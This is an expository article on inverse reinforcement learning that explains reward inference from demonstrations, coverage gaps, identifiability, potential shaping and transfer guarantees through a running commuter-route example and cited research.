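# Limits of Expert Demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning When They Do Not Cover Every Situation

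## How inverse reinforcement learning uses expert demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer goals from behaviour. An expert, usually a person, performs a task while a computer records what happens. An algorithm then searches for a goal that would account for the recorded behaviour, and a machine uses that goal to choose its own actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the goal as a numerical score, and the machine learns by trial and error how to earn a high one. These methods are called inverse because they start with the behaviour and infer the score.

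Researchers took up the inverse problem because goals are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and more. Both were competent drivers, but they doubted that they could state the right weights. Even for choosing a route, the obvious guess that drivers want the fastest one is often wrong. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite earlier research in which only 35% of the 2,517 routes that 102 drivers took were the fastest according to a popular commercial planner.

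Expert demonstrations cover only some situations. A month of one person's trips covers certain roads in certain weather, and a machine that acts on the goal inferred from those trips will eventually encounter other roads and weather. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in the draft textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that contemporary robots "inevitably encounter novel situations" that nobody can fully list beforehand. How well a goal inferred from the recorded situations works in other situations is an open question.

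### A commuter's roads

A commuter drives each morning from home to an office across a river. Each junction on her way is a *state*, and the roads leading out of it are the *actions* open to her. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. For example, turning onto the bridge road might give her a 90% chance of reaching the far bank and a 10% chance of waiting at a raised drawbridge. States, actions and dynamics together make up the environment. An environment with a score is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in this field, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

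The score is the *reward function*, which gives each state and action a number for how good it is. The commuter's reward function might subtract one point for every minute on the road and a few more for a toll. She cares about the total over the whole trip, so she may accept a slow street now for a clear crossing later. Most formulations also discount future rewards slightly, so a reward counts for less the later it comes.

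The commuter's *policy* gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. At the last junction before the river, she might take the bridge with probability 0.8 and the toll tunnel with probability 0.2. *Occupancy* is how often a policy visits each state and action. If she takes the bridge on sixteen of twenty trips and the tunnel on the other four, the bridge has an occupancy of 0.8 per trip, the tunnel 0.2, and a street on the other side of town 0. The policy's value is the sum of each occupancy multiplied by the matching reward. Occupancy depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, so a closed road changes it even if her policy stays the same. A *demonstration* is a record of the states she was in and the actions she took, such as the GPS log of one morning's drive.

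### From the record to a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The learner is given the environment and the expert's behaviour, which for the commuter are the road map, the odds of a raised drawbridge and her trips. It has to find the reward, which here is how much she minds a toll. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still starts from known dynamics and a set of expert trajectories. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, so every method needs a further rule for choosing among them.

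*Inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain scan* (2019) repeats an informal version of the problem that requires measurements of behaviour "over time, in a variety of circumstances". The standard formal version has no such requirement. The omission matters little when the expert's entire policy is available, as two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume, because a policy by definition covers every state of its environment. It matters more when the data is a GPS log, which does not cover every state.

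Abbeel and Ng worked from such logs. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties of a state. The commuter's features are minutes, tolls and bridges. The designer supplies the features but doesn't know the weights. Under that assumption, the value of a policy depends only on its average feature totals, so two policies with the same averages are equally good whatever the weights are. A machine that matches the commuter's average minutes, tolls and bridges therefore does as well as she does by her own standards, even if nobody learns her weights.

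Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature averages. It then picks the reward weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It repeats these steps until the widest margin falls below a small tolerance. Some mixture of the listed policies then has feature averages within that tolerance of the expert's and, if the weights are bounded in size, earns a total reward within the same tolerance. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations sufficient for this grows with the number of features, not the number of states. This is encouraging when demonstrations can't cover every state, such as every road in a city, because a modest number of features can describe the kinds of road.

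The guarantee applies to the environment where the demonstrations took place, with trips drawn from the same distribution of starting points. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward. Matching a commuter's averages in one city is therefore not enough reason to trust the resulting weights in another.

Nor do matched averages settle how the machine should behave in the first city. Ziebart and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could reproduce both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that one trip circling the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, excluded such solutions with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions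 over routes that match the averages, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. The result is a formula for how likely the expert is to take each route:

P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Σ exp(R(route′))

Here R(route) is the total reward along a route, and the sum in the denominator runs over every route the expert could have taken. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the bridge route is worth 1.4 points more than the tunnel route, the commuter takes it about four times as often, and if the gap is 3 points, about twenty times as often. The same formula can be used to infer rewards from choices, so sixteen bridge trips and four tunnel trips imply a gap of about 1.4 points. Such an expert is *soft-optimal*, meaning that better actions are more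 probable but worse ones still happen, so the method still works when the record includes a few poor choices.

To find the weights, the algorithm computes the occupancy that its current weights imply, converts that into expected feature totals, and compares them with the totals in the demonstrations. If the commuter pays fewer tolls than the model predicts, the weight on tolls goes down. The fitting ends when the totals agree. The 2008 formula is exact when the outcome of every action is certain. For chance events such as the drawbridge, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, makes each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the field's most popular formulation at the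 time.

The same demonstrations can imply different rewards under different choice models. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. The formula above gives each route a probability of one third. Some other models apply an exponential rule at each junction to the value of the best continuation, which gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. A commuter who used all three equally often would appear to have no preference under the formula above, but to prefer the two overlapping routes under these other models.

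### Copying the actions instead

*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the expert's action from the recorded state, without inferring a reward. This takes relatively little computation. Methods that infer a reward usually have to solve a planning problem repeatedly, and Ho, Gupta and Ermon point out in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that this keeps them from being directly applicable to large environments. Cloning is weak at junctions missing from the record, where the model can only extrapolate. One wrong turn puts the clone on a street the commuter never drove, where its next prediction is less reliable, so errors compound.

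Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks, a few of which carried a reward. One of the rival methods copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert before and moved at random elsewhere. The reward-learning algorithm came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations, because all 256 cells in a block shared a single weight and a visit to one cell was therefore informative about the other 255. The result is good evidence that a compact reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm features that exactly fitted the true reward, started the expert's trips at random points all over the grid, and tested the algorithm on the same grid.

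The larger promise of learning a reward is that it can still apply when the environment changes. Abbeel and Ng called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they described this as a presupposition of all reinforcement learning, not as something they had tested. If the commuter's bridge closes, the rule "take the bridge" becomes useless, but weights on minutes and tolls still rank the remaining routes, provided somebody supplies the new map. Ziebart and colleagues built their taxi-route model on this idea. It learns drivers' preferences for kinds of road rather than for particular roads. When a road becomes congested, its reward falls, and other routes become more probable even though their own rewards have not changed.

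Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same argument and credit it to Russell. They write that even a slight change in the dynamics is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. If the machine's environment contains new states, they think the learned reward probably "simply needs to be extended" to them. Extending it is harder than they imply, because there are no demonstrations for the new states.

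The *source* is the environment where the expert was observed, and the *target* is the one where the machine will act. *Transfer* means using a reward learned in the source to choose actions in the target. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the amount of true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

### Three ways to be unrepresentative

Arora and Doshi list generalising from partial coverage among the field's main challenges, along with ambiguity in the reward, sensitivity to the designer's choice of features and dynamics, and computation that grows with the size of the problem. They note that demonstrations often cover only a fraction of the possible states, and that larger problems need more demonstrations to keep the same coverage. *Coverage* here means how fully the demonstrations include the states, actions and features that matter in the target environment.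 Coverage can fall short in three ways, and more data of the same sort would help with only one of them.

The commuter may never have visited some states. States that appear in the demonstrations are *on-support* and the others are *off-support*. Demonstrations can still provide evidence about off-support states. If a toll tunnel lies close to her route and she never takes it, a soft-optimal model predicts a few tunnel trips, and learning lowers the weight on tolls because the log contains none. If the area has no toll roads, the toll total is zero for her and for every policy available there, so comparing them never changes the weight on tolls, however many months of driving the log contains. The weight keeps whatever value the designer's starting point or tie-breaking rule gave it, and it first affects route choices when the learned reward is used in a city with tolls.

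The environment's dynamics can change after the demonstrations are recorded. Suppose the log includes every junction in town, and then the drawbridge starts going up every other morning. The commuter still dislikes delay as much, but the best policy now uses streets she drove only once or twice, where the demonstrations constrain the reward only loosely. Errors in the learned reward for those streets did no harm while she had little reason to use them. Demonstrations that cover the source environment well can therefore cover the target environment poorly, even when the roads are the same.

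Demonstrations can also leave out contexts and people. Ziebart and colleagues showed 21 college students, all regular drivers, maps with familiar start and end points and asked which route they would take in six situations, including the morning rush hour, midnight and just after a snowfall. For the pair of endpoints the students knew best, they had seven routes to choose from, and no more than eight students chose the same one in any situation. Six students kept to one route throughout, eleven switched between two, and four used three. A log from only dry mornings, or from only one driver, would miss much of this variation. The gap is hard to detect if the log records junctions and turns but not snow, because the same junctions still appear to be covered when it snows. Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on 25 taxi drivers, and expected the ordinary motorists who would use it to choose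 less efficient routes and visit fewer destinations than the taxi drivers did.

The usual check on a learned reward is not well suited to finding these gaps. Arora and Doshi describe withholding some demonstrations during training and comparing them afterwards with the learned policy. But withheld trips by the same driver, in the same town and over the same weeks, leave out nearly all the same situations as the training trips. Arora and Doshi also describe a stricter measure, inverse learning error, which compares the value of the learned policy with that of the expert's policy across all states, including those the expert never visited. Computing it requires the true reward and dynamics, so it is mostly useful in simulations, where the researcher wrote both.

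## What stays unknown even when the expert's behaviour is fully known

Even an endless log would leave part of the commuter's reward function unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that an observer can watch the expert for as long as necessary. If she keeps returning to every state, the observer can eventually learn her exact policy by counting her choices in each state, and the exact dynamics by counting where each action leads. The remaining question is whether her policy and the dynamics together determine a single reward function, which is the problem of *identifiability*.

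Knowing everything an expert does doesn't reveal her reward function if she always takes the best action. A reward function that gives one point for whatever she does in each state, and nothing for any other action, fits her behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. A soft-optimal expert reveals more, because how often she takes her second choice shows how much worse it is than her first. Cao and colleagues proved that even these frequencies don't determine her reward function.

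### The road or where it leads

Suppose the commuter reaches a junction, A, where the left road leads to B and the right road to C. From B and from C there is only one way on, a single exit step to the office. There is no discounting. Here are two reward functions she might have, and how often each would send her left:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left road from A | 1 | −4 |
| Right road from A | 0 | 0 |
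| Exit from B | 0 | 5 |
| Exit from C | 0 | 0 |
| Goes left when left leads to B | 73% | 73% |
| Goes left when left leads to C | 73% | 2% |

Under reward 1, the commuter enjoys the left road itself, perhaps because it follows the river. Under reward 2, she dislikes the left road because it is full of potholes, but takes it because the street beyond B passes a good bakery. Under both rewards, going left is worth 1 in total and going right is worth 0, so a soft-optimal commuter goes left on 73% of mornings. GPS logs from this junction would therefore fit both rewards equally well, however many were collected.

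Then the city reroutes the left road so that it also ends at C. If she liked the road, she still prefers it. If she liked the bakery, the left road now has potholes and no bakery, and she takes it about 2% of the time. A machine that has learned reward 2 and always picks the best action under it will go right every morning. If reward 1 is the true one, its regret is one point per trip. If it has learned reward 1 and reward 2 is true, its regret is four points per trip. The source data can't be used to determine which mistake the machine is making.

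### One free number for every state

The second reward is the first with five points taken away on the road into B and given back on the way out. This kind of change is called *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it because designers often add extra rewards to help a machine learn faster, and they traced some well-known bugs in that practice to extra rewards of other kinds. The general form is:

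R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ is 1 if future rewards are not discounted and less than 1 if they are. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero where the trip ends. Along a route, each state's potential is counted once when the commuter arrives and once with the opposite sign when she leaves, so the two cancel and only the starting point's potential remains. The total reward of every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. In the example, B has a potential of −5 and every other state has a potential of zero.

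Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a soft-optimal expert. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, the rewards that fit are those of the form:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states to which the action might lead. For any function v, the formula gives a reward under which the expert's policy is exactly soft-optimal, and v(s) is the value she would then expect from state s onwards. At the junction, log π is about −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right. Setting v to 1.31 at A and zero at B and C gives reward 1. Changing v to 5 at B gives reward 2, and any other number there gives another reward that fits just as well.

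Counting the unknowns gives the same result. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one per state. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the expert's choices mixing her immediate reward with her preferences over where she ends up.

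Economists encountered this problem earlier. They need to know people's rewards to predict how those people will respond when a new policy changes their circumstances. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with a version of the result in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states to continuous states, such as a car's exact position and speed.

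Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Reward 2 is indistinguishable from the shaped reward only while the left road always leads to B. The formula with Φ subtracts five points when the commuter arrives at B, so the left road no longer incurs that loss once it leads somewhere else. Reward 2 subtracts the points for taking the left road, wherever it leads, so it fails as soon as the destination changes.

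Letting the learned reward depend on the destination leaves the difficulty in place and adds another. Suppose the drawbridge is up on 10% of mornings. The commuter may value a clear crossing at −1 and a raised bridge at −11, or she may not mind waiting and value both at −2. The average is −2 in both cases, so her choices are the same. If the bridge starts going up every other morning, the average falls to −6 in the first case and stays at −2 in the second. A toll tunnel worth −4 then becomes the better choice only in the first case.

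Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For any source and target dynamics, and any choice of a number for each state and action, some reward fits the source behaviour perfectly and has those numbers as its average rewards in the target wherever the dynamics have changed. Without further assumptions, the source data therefore place no useful limit on the reward there. Skalse and colleagues note that the proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the drawbridge ambiguity disappears but the two-road ambiguity remains.

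### Picking one reward anyway

There are several ways to make an algorithm return a single reward. One is *normalisation*, which fixes some of the free numbers by convention. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. If the reference actions are the right road and the two exits, and each is worth zero, only reward 1 is left. This makes the answer unique but no more likely to be true, because the convention would select reward 1 even if the commuter were going for the bakery.

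Assumptions about what the expert cares about can also settle the matter, if they are correct. Suppose the designer assumes that the commuter cares only about places, not roads. Then B must be worth one point more than C, and once both roads lead to C, she should be indifferent and go left half the time. The same log is therefore compatible with predictions of 2%, 50% and 73%, depending on the assumptions.

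With a suitable assumption of this kind, how much an observer can learn depends on the layout of the source environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grid worlds with the same two features arranged differently. Teaching in the first yields a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the second leaves a wider range of rewards possible, some of which fail in the first.

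A fixed deadline can also help. Cao and colleagues considered tasks of limited length in which the reward doesn't change over time. The expert may pass through the same state early on, when she still has much to gain, and again near the end, when she has little. Comparing her choices at the two times can separate the immediate reward from the future one, provided that the final reward is known, her actions differ enough in where they take her, and she can reach every state in the same number of steps. This doesn't work for the junction because she passes through it once per trip, always with the same distance to go.

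Another approach accepts the ambiguity and looks for a sensible policy in spite of it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the *feasible reward set*, which contains all the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. They sort existing methods into three groups:

- Best-case methods pick any reward in the set and hope that it is close enough to the truth.
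- Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.
- Average-case methods weight the rewards in the set and minimise the average regret.

If rewards 1 and 2 were the only candidates, a worst-case machine at the rerouted junction would go left one morning in five, for a regret of 0.8 whichever reward is true. An average-case machine that gave them equal weight would always go right. The real feasible set is unbounded, so the worst-case regret is infinite unless somebody limits the size of the rewards, and the data don't determine that limit. Equal weighting introduces a bias. Lazzati and Metelli showed that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They propose weights that avoid this bias, but the resulting policy is still a compromise between rewards that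 fit the demonstrations equally well.

### Watching the expert in a second environment

The most direct remedy is to observe the expert after the dynamics change. If someone records the commuter after the left road starts leading to C, the ambiguity disappears, because both roads now end in the same place and her choice depends only on the roads. If she still goes left on 73% of mornings, the left road is worth one point more than the right, and the exits from B and C are worth the same. If she goes left on 2%, the left road is worth four points less than the right, and the exit from B is worth five points more than the exit from C.

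Cao and colleagues proved that observing two experts who share a reward function can identify that function up to an added constant, if their environments differ in the right way. Each environment leaves one free number per state, but the two sets of numbers must produce the same reward, which can rule out every other possibility. In their setting, the constant doesn't change the expert's choices. The environments can even have the same dynamics if the experts discount the future at different rates.

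Their condition was hard to check, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test directly. For each action a, write T¹ₐ for the table of probabilities with which it leads from each state to each other state in the first environment, and T²ₐ for the same table in the second. With I as the identity matrix, each action contributes one block of rows:

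[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

Stacking the blocks for all the actions gives a matrix with two columns for every state, one for each environment's free number. Its rank is the number of linearly independent columns. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The rank cannot be 2|S| because adding a constant to the reward never changes either expert's behaviour, and each further drop in rank means there is another way to change the reward without changing that behaviour.

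Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Modest differences in dynamics can also satisfy the rank condition. On a grid of 100 cells, the two environments differed only in how often a move went astray, 20% in one and 40% in the other, and the researchers' algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant.

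Many environments contain an *exogenous variable*, which is one that changes regardless of what the expert does, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues proved that such a variable always leaves part of the reward unidentified, no matter how many experts are observed. For example, a commuter may enjoy sunny mornings, but her choice of road doesn't affect the weather, so her driving can't reveal how much she enjoys them.

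This need not harm transfer. If the weather is beyond the machine's control too, a mistake about the value of sunshine in itself won't affect its choice of route. Rolland and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement, that every reward fitting the two source experts should produce the right policy in one particular third environment. This holds exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In terms of the matrix, adding the third environment should raise the rank by exactly |S|, which is just enough to fix that environment's own free numbers. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits both source experts but gives a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

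Rolland and colleagues tested the weaker condition on a windy version of the grid, where the wind pushes the agent one cell in a random direction at each step. Because the wind is exogenous, the reward stayed unidentified however many experts they used. Once they had four experts, each with a different wind pattern, adding more did not narrow the reward further, and the learned reward produced the correct policy under wind patterns that none of the experts had faced. They conjecture that the number four is related to the number of possible wind directions.

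An investment model with 400 states gave a similar result. In it, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its choices. With two experts, the matrix had rank 552, well below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the condition for transfer to a third, much more volatile environment held. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

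### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition either holds or fails, but even when it holds, telling two rewards apart can take a lot of data. Suppose the second recording in the two-road example comes from a week when roadworks diverted the left road to C on only 2% of mornings. The two rewards now predict different behaviour, so they can be told apart in principle. But the commuter goes left 73% of the time under reward 1 and 71% under reward 2, and it would take about two thousand trips for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If the left road were diverted to C every morning, the predictions would be 73% and 2%, and a handful of trips would usually be enough.

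*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a worst-case example using environments with two states, one good and one bad, and two actions. In the first environment, the actions make no difference to what happens next. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect, and the rank condition holds however slight that effect is. Yet a reward that is the exact opposite of the true one, and so higher in the bad state, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment where actions do matter, a machine using that reward tends to leave the good state when it could stay.

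To measure how close two environments are to this situation, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat the changes in reward that an environment leaves undetermined as a flat surface in the space of possible rewards. Each environment has its own surface, and the true reward lies where the two meet. As with two lines on a map, a small error in either surface moves the meeting point only slightly if they cross at a right angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel. The rank condition checks whether the surfaces meet only in the harmless constant. *Principal angles*, which generalise the angle between two lines, measure how sharply they cross.

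The smallest principal angle is always zero because both surfaces contain the constant, so the second smallest, θ₂, is the one that matters. If each expert is within ε̂ of soft-optimal under the learned reward, the regret in any target environment with the same states and actions is at most:

ε̂ / (C · sin²(θ₂/2))

C is a constant that depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound, so the learned reward has to fit the experts four times as closely to give the same guarantee.

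A companion result shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to targets whose largest principal angle with the source is small. Minor changes in the dynamics therefore do limited harm, even when the reward is not identifiable. In the commuter's case, a reward that wrongly attaches the bakery's five points to the left road does little harm if the road fails to lead to B on one morning in a hundred.

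These guarantees are worst-case, and their constants are poor. With the usual entropy-based model of the expert, the bound for two experts includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). For four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that term alone is about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether better ones are possible. The bound also worsens as the expert becomes more consistent, because an expert who rarely takes her second choice reveals little about how close it was to her first.

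In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's simulations, the angle predicted transfer well. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and the chance of a gust varied from 1% to 100%. More frequent gusts made the angle larger. The learned reward then came closer to the true one and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but switched controls. Each run used between a thousand and a million demonstrations, far more than a human expert is likely to provide, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't show that it is practical with human experts.

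### What the proofs assume

All the positive results require a known model of behaviour, a rule that connects the expert's reward to her choices. For a soft-optimal expert, this includes a *temperature*, which sets how random her choices are. The formulas above use a temperature of 1, at which going left 73% of the time implies a gap of one point. At a temperature of 3, the same behaviour implies a gap of three points. An error in the temperature that is the same in every environment only rescales the reward. But if the commuter is more careless in one environment than in the other, an observer who assumes a single temperature will mistake some of the carelessness for information about the roads.

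Real people don't follow any of the standard models exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) argues that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, so every usable model will be partly wrong. Rolland and colleagues extended their results to a wider family of models in which something other than entropy keeps the expert's choices varied. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show that their guarantees still hold when the expert is misspecified, including when the temperature is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. This result is more reassuring for small departures from the model than for large ones, such as a driver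 who has misunderstood the road layout.

The experts in the two environments must also have the same reward function and choose among the same states and actions, and the observer must know the dynamics and the discount rates. Two drivers are unlikely to share exactly the same reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest that observers could instead use one expert who adapts as her environment changes over time. A commuter whose bridge closes for a month is roughly such an expert, once she has learned the new delays and as long as her preferences stay the same. Researchers who can choose the second environment, as Villin and colleagues do, can look for the one that reveals most about the reward.

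Finally, the proofs require full coverage of states and actions. Cao and colleagues assume that the expert visits every state infinitely often. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, and they suggest guaranteeing this by starting some trips from each state. The model already ensures coverage of the actions, because a soft-optimal expert eventually tries them all. But a real log of morning trips is limited in size, and nearly all the trips start from the same house.

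## What finite demonstrations leave open about unvisited states

The identifiability proofs assume the observer has unlimited time, but a real log is finite, and some actions never appear in it. Suppose junction A has a third road that the commuter has never taken, and the observer already knows that going left is worth 1 in total to the commuter and going right is worth 0.

If she always takes the best road, her avoidance of the third road shows only that it is worth at most 1. It could be a pleasant street worth 0.9, slightly worse than the left road, or it could run through a ford that would ruin her car and be worth −100. Her log would be the same in both cases, even after another million mornings. The difference doesn't matter to a machine driving for her while the left road is open. Once the left road closes, the machine must choose between the right road and the third. Going right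 has a regret of 0.9 if the third road is the pleasant street, and taking the third road has a regret of 100 if it leads through the ford.

A soft-optimal commuter would sometimes take the third road, and how often depends on its value:

| Value of the third road | Share of mornings she takes it | Expected uses in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 3,981 |
| −3 | 1.3% | 132 |
| −6 | 0.07% | 6.7 |
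| −9 | 0.003% | 0.33 |
| −100 | about 1 in 10⁴⁴ | 0 |

If a driver never takes a particular road, two weeks of trips are enough to rule out a reward of 0.9 for it. But even over 10,000 trips, about forty years of commuting, a road with a reward of −9 has a 72% chance of never appearing in the log, so its absence barely helps distinguish a reward of −9 from one of −100.

A log with no trips on the third road still puts an upper bound on that road's value. At the usual 95% confidence level, the bound is about −3.1 after 250 trips and about −6.8 after 10,000. It falls by another 2.3 with each tenfold increase in the number of trips, but no such log sets a lower bound. Pooling many drivers' logs would supply the trips sooner, but only if the drivers share a reward function.

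The upper bound on the third road's value is enough to choose a route if only the left road closes, because the right road is then clearly better. The lack of a lower bound matters if the right road closes too and the only alternative is to miss a day's work, which is worth −20. The machine should take the third road if it is worth −9 and stay at home if it is worth −100. This reasoning also assumes the soft-optimal model. A commuter who had never heard of the third road would produce the same log, and we would wrongly infer from the formula that she strongly disliked it.

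### Estimating every reward that fits

Some researchers try to describe the whole feasible reward set instead of picking one reward from it. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an expert who always acts optimally over a fixed number of steps, H. A reward fits her behaviour if and only if it has this form:

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − penalty(s, a)

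All three functions may vary from step to step. V can be any function that is zero after the last step, which gives the same freedom as potential shaping. The penalty is zero for actions she takes and can be any non-negative number for actions she never takes. At the junction, setting V to 1 at A and 0 elsewhere makes the left road worth 1. A penalty of 1 then makes the right road worth 0, and the third road's penalty can be any non-negative number, such as 0.1 or 101. The formula for a soft-optimal expert has log π(a|s) in place of the penalty. Enough data would determine that number, but no amount of data determines the penalty for an expert who is always optimal. Metelli and colleagues bound the set by requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1.

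They then asked how many samples it takes to estimate this set. Their standard of accuracy is that every reward in the true set must have a close match in the estimated set, and the other way round, where a close match differs by at most ε at every state, action and step. The estimate must meet this standard with probability at least 1 − δ. With S states and A actions, they proved that in the hardest environments every algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of:

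(H³SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

H² replaces H³ if the dynamics are the same at every step. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples required. With the constants in the theorem, an environment with 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and unchanging dynamics can require about 700,000 samples for an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure.

Most of this effort goes into actions the expert never takes. In the main version of the proof, the learner already knows the expert's policy and needs samples only to find out where actions lead. In one hard case, every action in a certain state is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad state, except for one action the expert doesn't take, which is slightly more likely to lead to the good one. The expert's choice can be optimal only if the reward penalizes that action enough to cancel its advantage, so the learner has to try every action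 to find out which one needs the penalty.

Metelli and colleagues also showed that a simple method comes within logarithmic factors of the minimum. It samples every action in every state at every step equally often until the estimates are precise enough. Both results assume that the learner can jump to any state and ask where an action leads and what the expert would do there. A learner that has only a GPS log can do neither, so 700,000 is an optimistic figure for it.

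Extra assumptions make the feasible set smaller, but they can also make it sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose the commuter cares only about places. One road leads to B slightly more than half the time and otherwise to C, while another leads to each equally often. If she picks the first road, she must like B at least as much as C. But if the observer estimates that the first road leads to B slightly less than half the time, the observer will conclude that she likes C at least as much as B. Metelli and colleagues give a similar example in which the true and estimated sets stay at least 1 apart, on a scale where the maximum is 2, however small the error.

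A large number of states is a further obstacle. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proved that estimating the feasible set can require expert samples in proportion to the number of states, even when the rewards and dynamics are weighted sums of known features and the learner can question the expert in any state. Abbeel and Ng's requirement grew only with the number of features because their goal was more modest. A learner can match the commuter's average tolls and minutes without knowing what she would do at every junction, but it needs that knowledge to list every reward that fits her behavior. The 2024 paper proposes grading rewards by how compatible they are with the demonstrations, which removes the dependence on the number of states in this setting. This doesn't recover how the true reward ranks policies other than the expert's,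 which the paper says we "do not and cannot know."

### When the log is all there is

Most observers have a fixed log of demonstrations and can't collect more. *Offline Inverse RL*, a second 2024 paper by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, argues that the usual definition of the feasible set doesn't suit this setting. That definition accepts a reward only if the expert's policy is optimal in every state, including states she never reaches, and the log doesn't show what she would do there. The paper's new definition accepts any reward under which her policy earns the highest possible total from her usual starting points.

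The justification for the change is that a machine trained on such a reward never reaches the other states, so its behaviour there is irrelevant. This is correct in the source environment, but the machine may reach those states if a road closes or it starts from a different house. The new definition constrains rewards in those states only enough to ensure that the expert had no reason to go there.

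A fixed log can't determine even the newly defined set, because whether a reward fits also depends on where the untried actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound it with two sets that the data can determine. The smaller contains the rewards that fit wherever the untried actions might lead, and the larger contains the rewards that fit for at least one of those possible outcomes. They proved that no tighter bounds are possible from the data.

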